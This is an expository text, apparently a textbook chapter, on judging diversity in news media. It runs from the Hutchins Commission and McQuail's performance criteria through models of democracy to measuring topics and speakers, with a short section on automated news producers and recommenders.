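# Judging News Diversity: Media Performance, the Public Interest and Automated News Producers

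## What news media are expected to deliver

Media performance is how well news media do what society expects of them, judged against stated standards. Researchers, regulators and public inquiries assess it to find out whether the newspapers, broadcasters and websites available to a population serve the public interest. The public interest here is the collective benefit people expect from news media, beyond what owners and individual customers want. One prominent standard is diversity, or how much news varies in a stated respect, such as its sources, topics, speakers or viewpoints. Legal texts often use the word "pluralism" instead. Article 11 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects media pluralism, but European lawyers have never agreed on a definition.

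A claim that a news supply serves the public badly has to rest on some account of what a society needs from its news. Personal taste, sales figures and compliance with the law are not enough. A town's only newspaper may sell well because it has no competitors, and a newspaper can obey every law and still leave its readers ignorant of what their council is doing. An influential account of what society needs from news appeared in the United States just after the Second World War.

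### The Hutchins Commission

In December 1942 Henry Luce of the magazine company Time, Inc. suggested to Robert Hutchins, the head of the University of Chicago, an inquiry into the freedom of the press. Hutchins chose a dozen other members, most of them professors and none a newspaperman. Their Commission on Freedom of the Press published *A Free and Responsible Press* (1947), usually known as the Hutchins report. Time, Inc. contributed $200,000 and Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. $15,000, but neither controlled the conclusions. The members used "press" to mean radio, films, magazines and books as well as newspapers.

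Their central argument was that press freedom no longer meant what it had when the First Amendment was adopted, because ownership had changed. In the eighteenth century presses were cheap, and a journeyman printer could borrow a few dollars and become a publisher. People expected newspapers to carry every view collectively, not individually, and a man who found his opinion missing could start his own paper. Readers mostly took the paper that agreed with them, but in a small town they also met their opponents face to face. Under those conditions, free expression needed little more than a government that did not interfere.

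By the 1940s most of that had gone, as the Commission's figures showed. The number of English-language dailies had fallen from a peak of 2,600 in 1909 to 1,750. Only 117 cities, about one in twelve of those with a daily newspaper, still had competing ones. Fourteen owners controlled a quarter of daily circulation, and establishing a successful new metropolitan daily cost between five and ten million dollars. In a hundred small communities the owner of the only newspaper also owned the only radio station. Over the same period people had come to depend more on the news. A farmer in the Midwest, for example, could learn about a strike in Detroit almost only from the mass media.

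From this the members concluded that protecting an owner from the state no longer protects the reader, because the owner can still shut out facts and opinions that he dislikes. The owner keeps his legal right to publish what he thinks. But citizens cannot do their part in governing without an adequate supply of news, and in the Commission's view this need itself has the standing of a right. The owner therefore owes the public an account of the service he gives.

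The weakest part of the argument is the inference that fewer owners mean poorer news. The Commission asked how far the fall in the number of outlets had reduced variety, but did not measure this systematically.

The Commission named five things that citizens had a right to expect from the press. The first was a true and full account of the day's events, with enough context for people to understand them. Accuracy and the separation of fact from opinion are part of this but not enough, because a report can be correct in every detail and still mislead. If a newspaper covers one violent incident between members of two racial groups and prints nothing else about how the groups get on, its readers will take the incident as typical.

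The press should also be a forum for comment and criticism. The largest outlets, the members wrote, should see themselves as "common carriers" of public discussion and publish important ideas that their owners reject. The term comes from transport law, where it describes a business, such as a railway, that must take all customers. A footnote explained that they did not mean a legal duty to accept everyone who asked for space. The members also wanted outlets to identify the source of each fact and argument, so that readers could judge how far to trust it.

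The members also required media to give a representative picture of the groups that make up society. As examples of failure, they cited magazine stories in which Black Americans appeared only as servants, and a run of films in which Chinese characters were always sinister drug addicts. The requirement applied to the images that media repeat as a whole, so no single story or film could meet or violate it alone.

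The remaining two requirements are broader. The press should present and clarify the society's goals and values, as a teacher would, without making the society look better than it is. News should also reach everybody, even though many people will not read most of it. The members reasoned that public opinion in a democracy has informal leaders whom nobody can list in advance, so the only way to inform them is to make news available to all.

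Some of these demands are easier to check than others. Whether a report is accurate, or whether a rural county can receive it, is a question of fact. It is much harder to decide whether newspapers have clarified a nation's values, and the members offered no method for doing so.

They also thought that no one medium could meet all five requirements and that some requirements did not apply to some outlets. Their ideal was a mixture of general outlets, which argue for their own views but present other people's fairly, and specialised outlets of advocacy, which cover what the general ones miss or distort. Judging one outlet is therefore not enough to judge the news supply as a whole. A trade union weekly that argues only the union case is doing its job, but a town with no other source of news is poorly served, through no fault of the weekly.

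### The press's reply and the fear of state control

Some of the press reacted furiously. The *Chicago Tribune* ran its news story under the headline "'A Free Press' (Hitler Style) Sought for U.S.", and the reporter who wrote it later expanded his attack into a book. The *Wall Street Journal* suggested that "responsibility" might turn out to be no different from censorship, and asked who could be sure enough of society's needs to say that the press had failed to meet them. *Editor & Publisher*, the newspaper trade magazine, gave the report thirteen pages in one issue, with straight news summaries beside critical articles and a hostile editorial. In the editorial, the magazine complained of missing evidence and "academic doubletalk", and warned that treating newspapers as common carriers would expose them to regulation.

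Later writers often remembered only this side. Blanchard (1977), in *The Hutchins Commission, The Press and the Responsibility Concept*, examined editorials in leading newspapers, along with eleven professional periodicals, and found a more mixed reception. The *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Christian Science Monitor* supported the report's main idea, though the *Times* doubted that press freedom was in as much danger as the Commission believed. The *Louisville Courier-Journal* and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* wanted more specific recommendations. Most of the professional periodicals treated the report with respect. Lyons (1947), reviewing *A Free and Responsible Press* in a journal published by Harvard's fellowship programme for journalists, called it a warning that press owners would find hard to dismiss. Much of the criticism was that the panel had included no newspaper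 people, done little research and named no offenders. Some editors pointed out that Louisville had excellent newspapers under a single owner, while Boston had several owners and mediocre newspapers.

The hostile editors made two separate objections. The first was that once somebody writes down what the press ought to do, a government may enforce it. The second was that nobody knows enough to say what society needs.

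The Commission had tried to reassure its readers about power in advance. Its members wrote that government ownership or control, or breaking up the largest companies, might cure the ills of the press only at the risk of killing its freedom. They wanted antitrust law used sparingly, and they put most of their hope in the press itself and in a public that would demand better. They also proposed a new independent agency to appraise the press and report every year, which even *Editor & Publisher* thought had some merit. But they added that if great private power stayed irresponsible, the government would step in as a last resort, and the First Amendment would then be amended. The members meant this as a forecast, but publishers who had spent a decade fighting the Roosevelt administration over labour and antitrust law could reasonably take it as a threat.

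More recent experience in Europe gives the objection some weight. In *Public Service Broadcasting*, the media scholar Denis McQuail described how public broadcasters in some countries have had to accept narrower and more detailed performance criteria to keep their funding, which threatens their independence. He added that commercial rivals may use the special duties of public broadcasters as an excuse for neglecting their own. Criteria seem to become a means of control when the people who apply them also decide on funding or licences. It therefore matters who assesses the media and what they can do with the result. But assessment itself is not improper, since a researcher or reader who finds a news supply poor cannot compel anyone to change it.

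The objection about knowledge is harder to answer. McQuail conceded that there is little agreement on what the public interest is. Some writers define it as what is best for most people in the long run, others as whatever the majority wants at a given moment, and those who hold the second view usually prefer to leave news to the market. Libertarians regard social obligations as interference with publishing, the marketplace and ownership rights. McQuail replied that media companies regularly accept obligations to their audiences, such as providing information or a platform for opinion, and that these can count as services to society without any loss of liberty. This shows that the press already accepts some expectations, but it doesn't settle which should count most. A careful assessor can only state the chosen ones openly so that others can dispute them.

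### McQuail's criteria

McQuail came to the subject in the 1970s, when he was seconded from the University of Southampton to direct research into newspaper content for the British Royal Commission on the Press of 1974–77. This public inquiry's brief included the editorial standards of newspapers and periodicals. In the preface to *Media Performance* (1992), he recalled finding rather little theory that suited the job and few coherent attempts to connect social theory to the kind of evidence the inquiry wanted. HMSO, the British government's publisher, published his study, *Analysis of newspaper content* (1977), in the inquiry's *Research series* of background reports, which also covered public attitudes to the press and concentration of ownership in provincial newspapers. The inquiry thus had separate evidence on who owned the papers, what was in them and what people thought of them. The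 Hutchins Commission had treated these subjects largely through testimony and argument.

In *Media Performance*, McQuail tried to link the values people already invoke in debates about press and broadcasting policy to things researchers can observe. He worked out what media would have to do to honour each value, then looked for evidence of it in media organisations or their output. If a political party complains of neglect, for example, the underlying value is equal treatment. The expectation might be that parties get coverage in some fair proportion, and a researcher could measure the minutes or column inches each party receives and compare the figures with a chosen standard. Every step involves a choice, so a critic who rejects the verdict can say at which step the assessor went wrong. This partly answers the *Wall Street Journal*'s question about who knows the needs of society.

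The criteria are freedom, equality, diversity, objectivity, order and culture. Under freedom, an assessor looks at whether outlets are independent of the state, owners, advertisers and powerful sources, and whether journalists use that independence, since a legally free newspaper may still never print anything that troubles people in power. Equality concerns fair access and fair treatment, with no special favours to one party or group. It is the only one of the six without its own part in *Media Performance*, and is covered mostly under diversity and objectivity, since both involve questions about who gets space and how evenly journalists treat them.

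Diversity means that news should reflect the differences in a society, give different voices access, and offer audiences a real choice. Objectivity has an informational side, which includes being accurate and complete enough to be useful, and an evaluative side, which includes balance between the parties to a dispute and neutral wording. Order includes avoiding harm, such as setting off panic or violence, and supporting solidarity through coverage that helps people recognise one another as members of the same society. Culture concerns the quality of what media offer, their support for a country's or a community's own language and way of life, and whose culture gets that support. How much weight each criterion deserves depends partly on the assessor's model of democracy.

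The criteria can conflict. Suppose that, on the second night of rioting after a police shooting, a local radio station interviews a young man who took part. He explains why he thinks the rioting was justified, a view no other outlet has broadcast. Airing the interview would make the city's news more diverse by adding a viewpoint that matters to events, but it may also damage order by bringing more people on to the streets that night. McQuail noted that theories of the press differ on this point. Some emphasise diversity, innovation and critical opposition, while others emphasise continuity, social harmony and public order. The station could reduce the conflict by waiting two days or by pairing the interview with a shopkeeper's account of the damage, but it could not remove it. An assessor who adds the criteria up into one mark resolves such conflicts through the choice of weights without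 showing it. It is therefore better to report the results separately.

Research in this tradition has tended to rely on counts of media content. This method suits diversity and parts of objectivity well but culture rather badly, and content counts alone do not show whether anybody read the news.

### Kinds of diversity

Calling a news supply diverse means little without specifying where the variety lies. Internal diversity is variety within one outlet or system, while external diversity is variety across all of them together. Suppose two towns each have four political parties. The first town has one newspaper, which gives regular space to all four parties, and the second has four newspapers, each of which argues for a different party. Both towns offer the same range of views, but someone who reads only one newspaper will see the views of all four parties in the first town and of only one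 in the second.

If a partisan buys the first town's only newspaper, three parties can vanish from the news at once, whereas a purchase in the second town changes one newspaper in four. External diversity is therefore harder for one owner to destroy, though internal diversity serves people who follow a single source. The Hutchins Commission favoured fair-minded general outlets with advocates around them, which would have provided some of both kinds of diversity.

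Diversity can also be divided by the stage at which one looks for variety. Philip Napoli wrote *Deconstructing the diversity principle* (1999) when the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had renewed its emphasis on diversity as a policy goal. He wanted regulators to be able to measure diversity, so he broke it into three components. Source diversity is variety in who produces the news, content diversity is variety in what they publish, and exposure diversity is variety in what people encounter.

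Regulators have often acted as if many owners would produce many kinds of news and audiences would then come across them. Either assumption can be wrong. The Commission on Freedom of the Press recorded a case in which having many owners did not produce varied news. In the 1940s, nearly three thousand of the about ten thousand weekly newspapers in the United States used an eight-page paper from the Western Newspaper Union, which had written, edited and printed four of the pages before the local publisher added anything. Counting publishers would have suggested thousands of sources, though a large part of the papers' content was identical. The Commission considered the central control of content through syndicates far more extensive than any control through ownership.

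The step from content to exposure can fail because people ignore most of what is available. Napoli (2011), in *Exposure Diversity Reconsidered*, argued that with so many outlets within reach, what people consume matters more than how many sources exist. He also asked whether policymakers should do anything if audiences choose to attend to a few sources that suit their tastes. The Hutchins Commission had avoided this question by asking only that news be available to everyone. A standard for exposure applies to what readers do as well as to what publishers offer, so libertarians will object to it more strongly.

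Assessors therefore have to report which kind of variety they measured and what standard they judged it by. Two assessors can agree on every figure and still disagree about the result if one thinks all groups should get equal space (open diversity) and the other thinks space should match each group's share of society (reflective diversity).

### Automated producers

The standards above developed around news that people wrote, edited and arranged. An automated producer is software that writes, rewrites, selects or summarises news with little or no human work on each item. The oldest and simplest kind fills a sentence template with figures from a database, as in reports of football scores or company earnings. Language models, which generate text from patterns learned in very large collections of writing, can produce whole articles on almost any subject. An established newsroom may publish these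 alongside its reporters' work, while some websites consist mostly or entirely of them and have few or no journalists. Recommenders choose and rank other people's items for each user. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D'Acunto, 2016) describes growing concern that filtering by personal preference will harm diversity and the quality of public discourse. AI assistants are chatbots and AI search features that write answers to questions, often citing web pages. A single assistant picks the sources, writes the text and delivers it, so source, content and exposure diversity can all depend on one answer.

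## Choosing the model of democracy behind the standard

Counting speakers or topics can show that news is varied, but not whether it has enough variety or the right kind. That depends on what the variety is for. Suppose a government plans to cap rent increases, and a news site publishes a short summary of the plan, written by a reporter or by software. The summary quotes the housing minister, who defends the cap; the finance minister, from another party in the coalition, who fears that builders will put up fewer flats; and an economist, who expects landlords to sell flats instead of letting them. It quotes no tenants. Two people can agree on these facts and still disagree about whether leaving out tenants is a fault, because they have different ideas of what citizens do in a democracy and what news they need to do it.

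Strömbäck (2005) complained in *In Search of a Standard* that critics of journalism often accuse the media of harming democracy without saying which kind of democracy they mean. One of his examples was the reporting of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern. The reporting did little for rational public debate, so it was a failure if democracy consists mainly of debate. But it exposed misconduct by an office-holder, which is useful to voters if democracy consists mainly of choosing and removing leaders. Theorists have described many models of democracy, and four of them cover most of what scholars have asked of news.

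### The liberal model

In the liberal model, citizens choose between competing politicians at elections and leave most of the governing to them. They therefore need to know what office-holders have done, what the parties promise and when someone in power has abused it. Ferree, Gamson and colleagues (2002), in *Four models of the public sphere in modern democracies*, worked out what several traditions of democratic theory imply about who should speak in the media, and how. In the tradition they called "representative liberal", elected politicians and spokespeople for large organisations should dominate the news, roughly in proportion to their votes or membership, and experts with no stake in the dispute should advise them. Everybody should stay calm and civil, and the media should turn to other subjects once the politicians have decided. Some writers in this tradition think public life goes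 better if most people stay out of policy debates, because most people know little about policy.

By this standard the rent summary largely passes. Politicians who answer to voters speak for two parties that disagree, and an expert explains a likely effect. Tenants have their own members of parliament, so leaving them out is no fault in itself. The choice of politicians is more doubtful for a liberal assessor, because both are ministers and voters can't compare a government with its rivals if they hear only from the government. *Seeing the whole picture* (Magin, Stark and colleagues, 2023), which tested liberal and deliberative measures on six German news outlets, argues that liberals should look for members of parliament as well as ministers, because parliament shows how much support each position has. The assessor should also check who pays the economist, since she isn't independent if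 a landlords' association does. Tenants could still earn a place through a large organisation, such as a tenants' union with half a million members.

How voters decide determines what else the summary should contain. If they look back and punish failure, they need the government's record, such as how many of the homes it promised have been built. Strömbäck thought journalists should then set the agenda themselves, and noted that politicians are likely to talk more about the future than the past. If voters look ahead and choose a programme, they need the opposition's housing plan beside the government's, and journalists can let the parties set the agenda.

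### The participatory model

Supporters of participatory democracy want citizens to join associations, campaign and help make decisions between elections as well as vote, partly because taking part makes people more capable citizens. On this view, news should equip and encourage them to do so. In Strömbäck's description, journalists would let citizens set the agenda, report how people solve problems as well as the problems themselves, and portray ordinary people as able to change things. Ferree and colleagues added that speakers need no credentials, and that slogans and angry speeches can be useful if they bring people into politics. Some participatory theorists, though, are warier of slogans and want a more reflective style.

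The rent summary fails this test. It leaves out the tenants and doesn't tell readers how they could influence the plan. Quoting a tenant might not help much. If she says only that she is afraid of losing her flat, the summary presents her as a victim. A better summary would report that a tenants' group is collecting evidence for the parliamentary committee and give the closing date. That would take one sentence, but an assessor who only counted speakers would miss the improvement.

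Many journalists would object that this turns them into campaigners. Public journalism, an American movement that tried to put similar ideas into practice, was controversial from the start. Strömbäck suspected that the two sides were assuming different models of democracy, with supporters thinking of a participatory or deliberative kind and opponents of a more limited, electoral one. In the rent case, an editor could meet part of the objection by giving landlords the same practical information.

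### The deliberative model

In the deliberative model, a decision is legitimate if it follows from public argument in which the people affected give reasons, listen to each other and are willing to change their minds. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas is the leading figure in this tradition. News should provide a place for the argument and help to keep it honest. Reporters should therefore credit a politician who gives up her position after hearing a better argument, but they now tend to accuse her of pandering.

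As Ferree and colleagues explained, Habermas accepted that governments, parliaments and courts settle routine matters without much public discussion. But when an important question of values is at stake, the debate should also include civil society, the groups that citizens form outside the state and business, especially small grassroots ones. The verdict on the rent summary therefore depends on the decision it covers. If the government were only adjusting an existing cap for inflation, two ministers and an economist might be enough. But a first cap raises the question of whether a home is property like any other, so the summary should include groups that speak for tenants and for landlords.

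The summary should also connect what the speakers say. The finance minister and the economist both predict fewer flats to rent. If the housing minister's quotation is about fairness, readers don't learn whether she has an answer to that prediction. The summary does well on civility, but it leaves out civil society and puts three quotations side by side without showing any exchange of reasons.

The demand for mutual respect has a weakness because it assumes that people agree on who deserves respect. Ferree and colleagues pointed out that someone who regards abortion as murder is unlikely to respect those who defend the doctors who perform it. Disputes about rent seldom go that deep, but some political disputes do, and in those the rules of deliberation may exclude one side before the argument begins.

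### The critical model

Critical theorists start from the fact that some people have much more power than others, including the power to decide what counts as a reasonable argument. Ferree and colleagues called their version "constructionist" and drew it largely from feminist writers such as Nancy Fraser and Iris Marion Young. Young argued that the calm, impersonal style of parliaments and courts favours the white, middle-class men who are used to it, and that stories can convey what formal argument leaves out. In her example, wheelchair users who want resources from a university make their case mainly by describing the obstacles they meet. On this view, news should seek out marginalised people, let them speak in their own way and question the line between private troubles and politics.

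Agonism is a closely related theory whose best-known advocate is the Belgian philosopher Chantal Mouffe. She holds that some political conflicts have no rational solution, so any apparent consensus leaves somebody out. Sax (2022), in *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory*, explained that Mouffe wants to turn enemies into adversaries, not to create as much conflict as possible. Adversaries may attack each other's ideas fiercely but accept each other's right to take part.

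The rent summary does worst here. The finance minister and the economist treat the cap as a question about the supply of flats, which experts can answer. A critical assessor would say that the summary hides a conflict that is also at stake, over how much of a tenant's wage a landlord may take. She would want to hear from a tenant who has moved four times in three years, and perhaps from a group that wants to abolish private letting. She would not want an article that called landlords parasites whom the city should drive out, because that treats them as enemies. Sax admitted that the line is sometimes hard to draw. His example was the coronavirus pandemic, when public debate had room for angry disputes about restrictions and vaccines but not for claims that the people in power were criminals out to harm the population.

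Ferree and colleagues reported that some critics find this model frustratingly abstract because its supporters seldom describe what good coverage would look like. Others think Mouffe caricatures Habermas, whose theory may leave more room for emotion and contest than she allows. If they are right, deliberative and agonistic theorists disagree less about the style of debate than about whether it should aim at agreement.

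Real coverage, like the invented summary, meets the standards of some models better than others. Ferree and colleagues applied their criteria to thirty years of writing about abortion in leading German and American newspapers. In Germany, state and party politicians dominated, experts and churches also took part, incivility was rare, and the subject faded after each authoritative decision. That comes close to the liberal ideal. American papers gave much more space to grassroots groups, ordinary people and personal stories, and the argument continued whatever the government decided, so they did better by participatory and critical standards. Neither country clearly met the deliberative standard. The study covered a single issue, and an unusually bitter one in the United States, so its findings can't describe either country's press in general. But anyone using them to say which country had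 the better coverage would first have to choose a model.

### Where the lists of models differ

Scholars divide the models of democracy slightly differently, and the difference sometimes changes the judgment of news diversity. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, worked out what three models would require of a recommender and briefly discussed a fourth, critical model.

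| Model | Ferree and colleagues | Strömbäck | Helberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Representative liberal | Procedural and competitive, as two models | Liberal |
| Participatory | Participatory liberal | Participatory | Participatory |
| Deliberative | Discursive | Deliberative | Deliberative |
| Critical | Constructionist | None | Brief mentions |

The biggest difference concerns the word "liberal". In Strömbäck's competitive model, voters need to know the parties' records and plans. In his procedural model, citizens need only respect democracy's rules. They don't have to follow the news or even vote, and the market will supply whatever information they want. Helberger's liberal model combines elements of both: people may read about celebrities all year, provided they know enough to vote. Suppose the news site had dropped the rent story because few readers clicked on it. That would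 be acceptable under the procedural model but a failure under the competitive one, although many writers would call both models liberal.

Participatory democrats can also disagree about how much space each view deserves. Helberger associated their model with equality rather than proportionality. A year later, *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which she co-wrote, described a participatory recommender as one that represents the main political viewpoints proportionally. If one person in twenty wants to abolish private letting, that view might get as much space as any other under the earlier description and very little under the later one. An assessor who names the participatory model therefore still has to choose between open and reflective diversity.

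Strömbäck's list has no critical model. Someone who relied on it could still fault the rent summary for leaving out tenants, but would have no criterion for objecting that the speakers had reduced a conflict of interests to a technical question.

### More variety is not always better

The Finnish media scholar Kari Karppinen argued in *Against Naïve Pluralism in Media Politics* (2007) that more voices and more choice are not good in themselves, and that a defence of pluralism has to deal with the unequal power of those who speak. If so, a standard cannot avoid choosing a model of democracy by asking for as much variety as possible. In later work, which Sax summarised, Karppinen suggested using "diversity" as a neutral word for measurable variation in content, outlets or owners, and "pluralism" for the principle by which people judge that variation. Pluralism in this sense requires a theory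 of democracy.

The Belgian scholars Danielle Raeijmaekers and Pieter Maeseele made a related case from agonistic theory. They argued that research on pluralism in the news rarely starts from ideology and contestation, that is, from whether news lets people challenge the assumptions of a debate. For example, adding a banker, a builder and two more economists to the rent summary would more than double the number of speakers. Their forecasts of how many flats will disappear from the market might disagree sharply, but nobody would have asked whether supply is the right thing to argue about.

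Freedman argues in *Promoting Diversity and Pluralism in Contemporary Communication Policies* (2005) that officials have made the mistake on a larger scale. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission reviewed its ownership rules and recommended raising the cap on the share of the national audience that one television company could reach from 35 to 45 per cent. The review referred to diversity 599 times, but Freedman thought that the officials meant the number of options and paid little attention to how much they differed. The word count is weak evidence of what they meant, but he also cited the regulator's chairman, Michael Powell, who offered the large number of film, sport and news channels as evidence that the media already served people's diverse tastes. Having both film and sports channels gives viewers a real choice, but it doesn't help a voter who wants to hear the case against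 the government.

These arguments show that variety is not sufficient, but it still has value, since nobody can challenge the assumptions of a debate when the news carries only one view. Under some models, news can also be too varied. Magin and colleagues warned that too much variety may fragment public debate, so that citizens lose sight of the problems they have to solve together.

Deciding which conflict the news has hidden is a political judgement, and a critic will easily conclude that the missing alternative is the one she favours. An assessor can limit this danger by looking for evidence of the conflict outside the news. If tenants' groups have told parliament that the real issue is the landlords' power to evict, that argument exists in society, and the assessor can count its absence from the coverage as a finding. Its absence shows much less if the assessor thought of the argument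 herself.

### How much citizens need to know

All but the procedural model require citizens to learn a fair amount from the news. In 2003 the American political scientist John Zaller argued that the usual ideal, which he called the "full news standard", was unrealistic because it expected the media to keep citizens broadly informed about public affairs. He proposed a "burglar alarm" standard instead. Because most people only glance at the news, journalists should sound the alarm about the few matters that need urgent attention. Under this standard, coverage may be dramatic and entertaining, and reporters may even simulate some drama if events lack it.

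Zaller's standard is lower, but it still requires diversity, because he wanted parties and interest groups to have ample opportunity to express opposing views. The rent summary could fail even this standard, since it is unlikely to catch the attention of anyone who was not already interested and it includes nothing from the opposition.

Lance Bennett replied to Zaller the same year in *The Burglar Alarm That Just Keeps Ringing*. He mainly argued that the media already behave like alarms, but bad ones that ring constantly over trivial or misleading stories and often stay silent about serious problems. This is a strong objection, since people learn to ignore an alarm that rings every day. Zaller's standard works only if journalists can tell an emergency from a good story, and it gives commercial newsrooms a strong incentive to treat a good story as an emergency.

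Strömbäck objected instead that the alarm standard came from procedural democracy, because it let the public's own interests determine what news the media should provide. Voters in a competitive democracy need fuller and more factual information, and blurring the line between fact and fiction serves them badly. But he also listed sounding the alarm about wrongdoing among the tasks of news in the competitive model. The alarm standard is best understood as the part of the liberal standard that covers the watchdog's work but not the comparison of parties.

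Zaller was right that a standard nobody can meet is of little use. Nielsen, in *The one thing journalism just might do for democracy*, likewise argued that expectations should be based on what existing journalism could conceivably do and what journalists actually want to do. A 150-word summary can't contain a full deliberation about property rights, and an assessor who expects one will fail every summary of that length. But if the standard requires only what newsrooms already produce, an assessor can't use it to show that they produce too little.

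Zaller and the defenders of full news argued mostly about how much information citizens need. Mauro Porto's *Frame Diversity and Citizen Competence* (2007) instead describes an "interpreting citizen" who understands politics with the help of frames, which are interpretations that indicate what a problem is, who caused it and what people should do about it. This citizen needs competing interpretations more than complete facts, so good news offers several of them. High rents, for example, may result from too little building, investors who buy up flats, weak protection against eviction or low wages. A reader who knows every statistic about building but has met no other explanation may be worse placed to judge the rent cap than someone who knows fewer figures but has met all four explanations.

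Porto's idea is useful under every model except the procedural one. It accounts for differences in interpretation that a list of speakers can miss, since a tenant may repeat the minister's argument. But if a speaker blames high rents on a wave of immigration that never happened, including this explanation alongside the others leaves readers worse off unless the summary also gives the immigration figures. Readers therefore need enough reliable facts to choose between competing interpretations.

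### What research on recommenders assumes

Researchers who design and test news recommenders have had to turn diversity into something a computer can calculate, and many have chosen a model of democracy without saying so. In *Diversifying for Democracy* (2024), Møller Hartley and Petrucci studied 57 articles from computer science and the social sciences, published between 2011 and August 2024. They examined which problem diversity was supposed to solve in each article and how the researchers measured diversity. Until about 2018, computer scientists mostly wanted diversity to keep readers from getting bored with similar recommendations. Later articles focused more on democracy, especially the fear of filter bubbles, in which people see only news that suits their existing interests and opinions.

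Although researchers' reasons for measuring diversity changed, most still measured the variety of topics or of political views on a left-right scale. Møller Hartley and Petrucci concluded that these measures fit Strömbäck's competitive model, in which a voter needs to know about the main issues and positions. They found almost nothing that corresponded to participatory or deliberative aims, such as letting citizens set the agenda or connecting active citizens with each other. A recommender could score well by offering a reader one left-wing and one right-wing article about the rent cap, even if both articles quoted only ministers.

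The finding is based on their reading of a fairly small sample, and they described the pattern without counting how many articles fitted each model. They also noticed that the fit with the competitive model is incomplete. Under that model news should scrutinise people in power, and you can't tell whether it does from the spread of topics and opinions, so the usual measures cover about half of the liberal standard.

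Sax judged that research in this field draws mainly on both liberal and deliberative theory, which seems to contradict Møller Hartley and Petrucci. The likely explanation is that he looked at the theories scholars invoke, while they also looked at what scholars measure. A researcher can write an introduction about public debate and then count topics. Beyond research on recommenders, Magin and colleagues noted that most studies of diversity in news content also rely on the liberal model, often only implicitly. The method section, where researchers explain what they counted, is therefore a more reliable guide to the model behind a diversity score than the introduction.

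### Choosing and declaring a model

Vrijenhoek and colleagues wrote that no model is inherently better than another and that media companies should choose the one that suits their mission. This is sensible advice for an editor designing a service, but it is less helpful to an outside assessor, because a company could choose whichever model its news already satisfies.

A better rule is to choose the model according to the job the news has to do, before seeing the results, and to publish the choice with the verdict. The job may come from a duty the producer has accepted, such as a public broadcaster's charter, or from what people use the service for. The liberal model suits a guide to the parties before an election, and the participatory model suits a city website that reports planning decisions while residents can still influence them. The deliberative model suits a programme that stages debates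 about questions of value, and the critical model suits a station for people whom other media ignore. If the job is unclear, as it often is with a general news summary, the assessor should apply two models that are likely to give different results and report both.

Naming the model is not enough, because scholars use the same names to mean quite different things. The declaration should list what the news must contain, in terms another person could check. It should also state the scope of the judgement. Leaving tenants out of a summary matters less if the same site interviewed three of them that morning, and more if the summary is all that most readers will see.

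A declaration for the rent summary might read, "This assessment uses the competitive liberal model because the site offers itself as a guide for voters. It requires the positions of the main parties, including the opposition, and one independent expert. It covers everything the site published about the cap in the week before the vote. The coverage fails because no opposition politician appeared. It would also fail under the participatory model, because no tenant spoke and readers did not learn how to give evidence."

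## Deciding what to count: topics, speakers or viewpoints

An assessor who has stated her model of democracy knows what she wants from the news, but she still has to turn that into something she can count. She must choose which outlets and period to cover, what unit to score, which feature of the news should vary, and which people or software will record that feature. Any of these choices can change her judgment.

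### Outlets, period and unit

Researchers tend to study the news that is easiest to collect. Hendrickx and Pakvis (2022), in *News content analyses in the 21st century*, sorted the abstracts of 2,909 studies published between 2001 and 2020 by the kind of outlet examined. Printed newspapers alone accounted for 57 per cent of the studies, online news for 10 per cent and radio for 0.4 per cent. Newspapers are easier to collect because a printed issue doesn't change, while a news site changes by the hour. But a 2021 survey they cite found that online platforms, including social media, were the main source of news in 43 of 46 countries, so much of what scholars know about news diversity describes a medium that is losing readers.

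The period matters because different people make news at different times. In the week of the vote on the rent cap, politicians will dominate the coverage because they are the ones voting. Three months earlier, while a parliamentary committee was taking evidence, tenants' groups and landlords would have had more to say. The week of the vote may be the right choice for judging a voters' guide, but it isn't a fair sample of how a site covers housing.

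Search terms can distort a sample in the same way. An assessor who collects every article containing "rent cap" will miss a report on evictions that never uses the phrase, and that may be the only report in which a tenant speaks. Masini and Van Aelst (2017), in *Actor diversity and viewpoint diversity*, studied immigration coverage in six newspapers in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, between January 2013 and April 2014. They searched for many Dutch terms, including those for refugees, asylum and people smuggling, and filtered the results down to 642 articles. They left out the integration of immigrants, reasonably treating it as a separate subject, so their results don't apply to articles about immigrants as settled neighbours or colleagues.

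Diversity can be measured in a single item, an outlet or the whole news supply. Masini and Van Aelst scored single articles and sorted the viewpoints in them into three groups: negative ones, which presented immigration as a threat or immigrants in a bad light; ones that presented immigrants as victims; and positive ones. The papers averaged between 1.17 and 1.31 articles on days when they covered immigration, and a further article seldom added a viewpoint, so one article usually contained the viewpoints a reader would find in the paper that day. All six papers averaged less than one viewpoint per article, so many articles must have contained none, and some of those may have been plain factual reports.

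The same data look different when added up by newspaper. *De Tijd*, once a purely financial daily, averaged only 0.86 viewpoints per article. But over the sixteen months, 31 per cent of its viewpoints were negative, 33 per cent presented immigrants as victims and 36 per cent were positive. A regular reader would have met all three in nearly equal amounts, though rarely in the same article. *Het Nieuwsblad* averaged 0.66, and only 2 per cent of its viewpoints were positive, so even a daily reader would rarely have met one. A deliberative assessor, who wants arguments to appear alongside replies to them, has a reason to score single articles. A liberal assessor could score whole newspapers, or even the whole news supply, where one-sided papers can balance each other.

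### Topics

Topic diversity is the range of subjects that news covers. Coders usually give each article one main topic from a fixed list. Magin and colleagues used 31 topics and condensed them into nine, including migration, social policy, and economy and finance. A longer list can make the same coverage look more varied. Reports on interest rates, car exports and empty shops all fall under economy and finance in the nine-topic list, but a longer one might separate them. Diversity scores are therefore comparable only if the coders used the same list.

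A count of topics can show whether readers hear about schools as well as crime. It can't show the range of opinion within a topic, since ten articles on a rent cap count as one topic however many sides of the argument they present. It also can't show when a newspaper explains different topics in the same way, for example by blaming regulation for high rents, hospital queues and failing farms.

### Speakers

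Actor diversity is the range of people and organisations that news items quote or report. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) found that researchers most often call it "source diversity", the term Napoli used for variety among the producers of news. High source diversity in a study may therefore mean either that many companies own the outlets or that the outlets quote many kinds of people.

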